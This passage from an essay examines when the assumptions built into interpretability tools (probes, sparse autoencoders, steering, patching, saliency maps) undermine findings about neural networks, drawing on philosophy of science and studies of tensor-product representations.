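Some newer methods are not limited to finding linear directions. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text, using a method called natural language autoencoders. Because the output is text rather than a list of directions, researchers could use it to look for things that linear tools miss. But the method can describe only what Claude can put into words, and a fluent description may be wrong.

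## When dependence on a tool undermines a finding

Researchers have changed tools several times while mostly continuing to assume linearity. Whether this matters depends on when an assumption built into a tool makes its results worthless. Sceptics often reason like this:

1. The tool assumes that networks have a certain structure.
2. Researchers who use the tool would find that structure whether or not it was there.
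3. So finding it is no evidence that it is there.

Every interpretability tool assumes some structure, so if that alone discredited a finding, it would discredit every finding. The argument against a finding depends on the claim that the tool reports the structure even when it is missing, which may be true of some tools and not others.

Bayes's rule, which gave the answer of .41 in the cab problem, shows why the premise matters so much:

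odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the structure is there) / P(result if it is not)

Suppose a researcher gives even odds that a layer has a direction for French, and that a probe would score above 95 per cent on 90 per cent of layers with such a direction and 10 per cent of layers without one. A score above 95 per cent is then nine times as likely if the direction exists, so it raises the odds to 9 to 1. An autoencoder would return a list of directions from any layer, so getting a list leaves the odds even. In practice, researchers rarely know how often a tool gives false positives, but they can estimate the rate with null tests.

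The ratio can differ between results from the same tool. An autoencoder's accurate reconstruction of activations from only a few features at a time can be evidence even when its list of features is not.

### A clear case of false alarms

The false-alarm premise is true of many saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to have mattered most to a network's decision. If the map of a cat photograph highlights the ears, a researcher may conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. Adebayo and colleagues tested a range of saliency methods in 2018, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) recount in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Many of the methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones, or trained it on shuffled labels. An edge detector, which uses no information about any network, often produced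 similar maps too.

Many saliency methods use gradients, which tend to pick out edges. People also find edges meaningful, so the maps looked sensible whatever the network was doing. Two other studies tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's answers. One found no improvement, and the other found only a small one.

The failures of saliency maps count against those particular methods and are not a reason to dismiss probes or patching. Some researchers used these failures to design better methods.

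### Where a theory came from

How someone came to accept a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is justified. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the two in 1938 as the contexts of discovery and justification. People who reject a claim because of its origin confuse them, a mistake known as the genetic fallacy. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of it while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail.

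Gigerenzer avoids this mistake by arguing that knowing a theory's origin helps critics find its limits. Gigerenzer and Sturm explain that a metaphor emphasises some aspects of a thing and leaves out others. Sigmund Freud compared memory to a writing pad with a wax layer under a clear sheet. Lifting the sheet clears the page but leaves a trace in the wax. Freud noticed that the pad, unlike memory, cannot bring the writing back by itself. The more successful a metaphor is, the more easily scientists forget such gaps. Similarly, anyone who knows that linear tools add vectors can ask what addition leaves out. For example, it leaves out order, since 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 are the same.

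Knowing where an idea came from also helps to expose the circular testing that Gigerenzer and Sturm warned about. Researchers who get an idea from an autoencoder often test it with the same autoencoder, whereas chemists tested the benzene ring independently of the dream that suggested it. Researchers who know that an idea came from a tool can tell which results to check for false alarms.

Gigerenzer and Sturm also quote an objection to their account of how theories spread, which is that if changes in scientific institutions can persuade scientists to believe a theory, it is hard to see how those scientists are tracking the truth. This would be a serious problem if such changes were enough to settle which theories people accept. But a tool can be necessary for accepting a theory without being enough. Astronomers needed telescopes to discover that Jupiter has moons, but having telescopes didn't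 settle what they would find, since they see no moons around Venus through the same telescopes.

### Working with assumptions

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers cannot avoid assumptions and should state them. Sparse autoencoders already assume that features are sparse and linear, and choosing a TopK or JumpReLU design adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weak and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can separate the underlying factors in data without some assumption about those factors. They also think that researchers who believe they have no assumptions are especially likely to have wrong ones.

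They do not conclude that all explanations are equally good. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations, so getting the same output is not enough. They also say that activations represent a property only if the activations contain information about it, the network uses that information, and changing the activations can make the network treat an input as having the property when it does not. A proposed feature can fail any of these conditions. The fact that all interpretation depends on theory therefore supports the premise that tools assume a structure, but not the false-alarm premise.

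In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no level is the only real one. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Philosophy can help by making researchers defend their choice of parts instead of treating it as a technical detail.

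This would settle some disputes, because neurons and circuits can both be useful parts at different levels. But some divisions would still be wrong. A biologist can study an animal's cells or organs, but not an organ it lacks. Similarly, a "red square" feature is the wrong part for explaining a network that handles colour and shape separately.

Other researchers put more weight on tests than on concepts. Leavitt and Morcos accept hypotheses that come from an intuitive picture if researchers then test them, perhaps with another method. Their advice fits Reichenbach's distinction, since a tool that is too unreliable to justify a theory may still be good for suggesting one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want theories of learning in neural networks to make quantitative predictions that experiments could refute. They compare this project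 to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. However, their theories mostly predict coarse statistics, and a correct prediction of a network's average error would not show whether the network represents French as a direction.

### Intervention

The philosopher Ian Hacking similarly emphasized experiments in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He argued that scientists have the best reason to believe in something unobservable when they can use it to investigate something else. He described physicists who searched for quarks by measuring tiny electric charges on a metal ball. They changed the ball's charge by spraying it with positrons, so they were relying on positrons rather than testing whether positrons exist.

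Most steering experiments fall short of this, because researchers add a direction for refusal and then check whether the model refuses. Researchers studying Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer when they used a direction associated with being tested to study something else, how the model behaved when it did not suspect a test. Their conclusion depends on how good their evidence is that the direction affects awareness of tests and not, for example, caution in general.

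Hacking thought such experiments justify belief in positrons but not in any particular theory of them. Likewise, successful steering shows that something along a direction affects the model's behaviour, but not what form the model's own representation takes.

### Agreement between methods

William Wimsatt, another philosopher of science, argued in 1981 that agreement between independent methods is a good sign that a finding is real. In Hacking's example, small dots in blood platelets appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. These instruments rely on different physical processes, so the dots are unlikely to be an artefact of both.

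Independence between methods makes a large difference to the odds. If two methods each have a ratio of 9 and their errors are unrelated, the combined ratio is 81. If they always give false alarms on the same networks, a second positive result leaves the ratio at 9.

Wimsatt warned that methods can share a fault without anyone noticing. Many of biologists' mathematical models seemed to show that natural selection between groups of animals hardly matters. Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it had seemed.

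Probes, autoencoders and steering may have the same problem, depending on the claim. They are reasonably independent tests of whether a layer contains information about the day of the week and whether the model uses it, but not of whether each day has its own direction. For the first claim, their differences help, since a probe needs labels, an autoencoder does not, and steering is measured by its effect on the model's output.

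Even when the days lie on a circle, as in the earlier example, a probe, an autoencoder and steering can all agree on a direction for Tuesday. The probe and the autoencoder can both pick out (0.62, 0.78). Steering by adding twice that direction to Wednesday's activation, (−0.22, 0.97), gives (1.02, 2.53), which scores about 2.6 for Tuesday and 2.2 for Wednesday. If the model outputs the day with the highest score, it will now output "Tuesday".

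A different comparison could distinguish the two theories. The steered activation is about 2.7 units from the centre, while the activation for every real day is 1 unit away. If the model uses the circle, rotating Wednesday's activation back to Tuesday's position should disturb the model's other behaviour less than pushing the activation along a straight line.

Methods for finding circuits also share assumptions. Patching, switching neurons off and estimating effects from gradients all measure how the output responds to a change inside the network. When they agree, researchers have good evidence that a part matters. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the network does the task with a small circuit, because researchers usually keep only the parts with the largest effects, whichever method they use. Predictions about something these methods don't measure give more independent evidence.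 For example, the coset account of card shuffling implied that networks would do better with the absolute value in place of the ReLU, and they did.

### Thermometers without a standard

Sometimes researchers have no independent method. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how early scientists faced this problem with thermometers. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

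In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well, even when he filled them with air at different densities. He could therefore prefer air to mercury without knowing the true temperature. The test could not prove that air thermometers were right, since they might all have shared an error.

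Autoencoders do badly on a simple version of Regnault's test because their lists of features often differ between training runs. But different lists may describe the same curve, so comparing the shapes that groups of features describe would be fairer. Researchers could also apply the test to linear probes by training probes for the same property on several unrelated datasets and checking whether their directions agree.

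Chang also describes how scientists can start with an imperfect standard and improve it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they could feel, and later used thermometers to correct their sense of touch. Researchers have begun to do something similar with neurons. They first described neurons by the passages that activated them, then used the neurons' effects to revise those descriptions. They also have an advantage over Regnault, because they can build networks whose features they already know.

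### A rival explanation of the same successes

Agreement and successful intervention may not settle which theory is right. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that networks represent combinations of symbols. Such representations would let networks track word order, which a simple sum of word vectors loses.

They propose that networks use Smolensky's 1990 scheme, which gives each word (a "filler") and each position (a "role") its own vector. To combine a filler with a role, one multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗. The activation is then

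h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where W and b only stretch, rotate and shift the result.

For example, let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Ignoring the verb, W and b, "cats chase dogs" is

(1, 0, 2, 0) + (0, 3, 0, 1) = (1, 3, 2, 1)

and "dogs chase cats" is (3, 1, 1, 2). A plain sum of the two words would be (4, 3) for both sentences.

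*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows that the usual linear tools would all work on such a network. In the example, the first and third numbers give the subject's vector, so a linear probe can read it. Replacing "cats" with "dogs" as the subject adds (2, 0, −1, 0) whatever the object is, so a fixed vector can steer the sentence and patching will have the expected effect. Each combination, such as "cats as subject", has a fixed vector, so an autoencoder can describe the activation as a sum of a few directions.

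Zhang and McCoy then fitted the formula to real models, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They used it to build versions of the tools. Their probes were about as accurate as trained ones. Their autoencoders explained 96 per cent of the variation on average, slightly less than trained autoencoders. In three language models, patches calculated from the formula had almost the same effects as ordinary patches.

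These results show that a tool's success may reveal little about the structure behind it. A network could store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated directions, or build both from shared parts. This dataset has 5 verbs and 77 occupations that can each be a subject or an object, so the network would need 159 separate directions under the first theory, but only 82 word vectors and 3 role vectors under the second. Ordinary probes, autoencoders and patching would succeed either way. The theories are closely related, though. The second, symbolic theory keeps the idea that activations are sums of vectors and adds a claim about how those vectors are made.

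McCoy and colleagues found a test that can tell them apart. They withheld some combinations while fitting the formula, such as C in third place in a list of letters. If the network stores each combination separately, the formula has no basis for predicting the missing ones. With three missing letters and three empty places, guessing would put them all in the right places one time in six. The formula did better than guessing for nearly all the networks they tested. The exceptions included the language model GPT-OSS when doing arithmetic.

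They also checked for false alarms by running their method on networks they knew lacked shared parts. The method failed on the missing combinations, so its success on other networks is evidence that those networks have shared parts.

Their interventions are also impressive. When they edited GPT-OSS's activations for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the average success rate was about 90 per cent.

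Another result from McCoy and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop. For complex sentences, it was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent when they gave it activations calculated from the formula. They take this difference as a sign that the network has a noisy version of the symbolic structure. But they gave the formula every word and its position, so the calculated activations may contain information that the network had lost. They accept that a successful fit does not show that the network contains everything in the formula. They also chose the roles by hand and do not claim that networks calculate tensor products.

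### The same question on an Othello board

The linear probes for Othello-GPT use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that instead combines vectors for squares with vectors for their states. It was 99 per cent accurate with a little over half as many parameters as the linear probes, and its weights nearly reproduced the original directions. When they used either kind of probe to change the represented board, the network's predicted moves had almost no errors, so intervention could not show which description was better.

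They also trained the new probe on two artificial baselines. In one, they gave every combination of square and state its own random vector and summed these vectors for boards from real games. In the other, they used randomly filled boards. They then measured how well the distance between two squares on the board predicted the similarity of their vectors in the probe.

| Source of the probe's training data | Accuracy | Variation in similarity explained by distance |
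| --- | --- | --- |
| Othello-GPT | 99% | 54% |
| Random vectors, boards from real games | 99% | 24% |
| Boards filled at random | 99% | 3% |

The false-alarm premise is true of the accuracy score but not of the board's layout. The probe was just as accurate on vectors with no shared parts, but the layout was clearest in the probe trained on Othello-GPT. Some of the layout also appeared with random vectors, so a researcher without that baseline would have overestimated the evidence. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't claim that the network itself represents the board in this way.

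### Practices that test each step

When a tool assumes a structure, researchers can address this by stating what the tool cannot show. Those who use an autoencoder could state that it gives each feature one direction, ignores weak features, and can show order only as separate features. They should also say whether "feature" means something inside the network, which Williams and colleagues call the vehicle, or a property of the input, which they call the content.

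To test the false-alarm premise, researchers need to apply the tool to a system that lacks the structure. They should do this for each measurement they rely on, because a tool's accuracy may be uninformative even when another of its results is informative. The comparison should be as close as possible to the real case. For example, random vectors for real Othello boards were a harder test than random boards because the real boards kept the patterns of actual games. As Leavitt and Morcos recommend, researchers should decide beforehand which result would count against their hypothesis. Withholding combinations, as McCoy and colleagues did, is especially useful because it can distinguish two theories that both predict the tool's usual success.

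If the false-alarm premise is true of a result, that result is no evidence for the theory, but other evidence may still support it. Researchers then need a method that does not share the tool's assumption. Williams and colleagues suggest looking for signs of a particular algorithm in a model's behaviour, including how it fails in unusual cases. For example, if a model adds by combining a rough estimate of the answer's size with a separately computed last digit, many of its mistakes should be off by a multiple of ten, such as 85 or 105 for 36 + 59. Forgetting to carry the one also gives 85, so the researcher should check whether the model makes the same kind of mistake on sums like 32 + 51, where there is nothing to carry.
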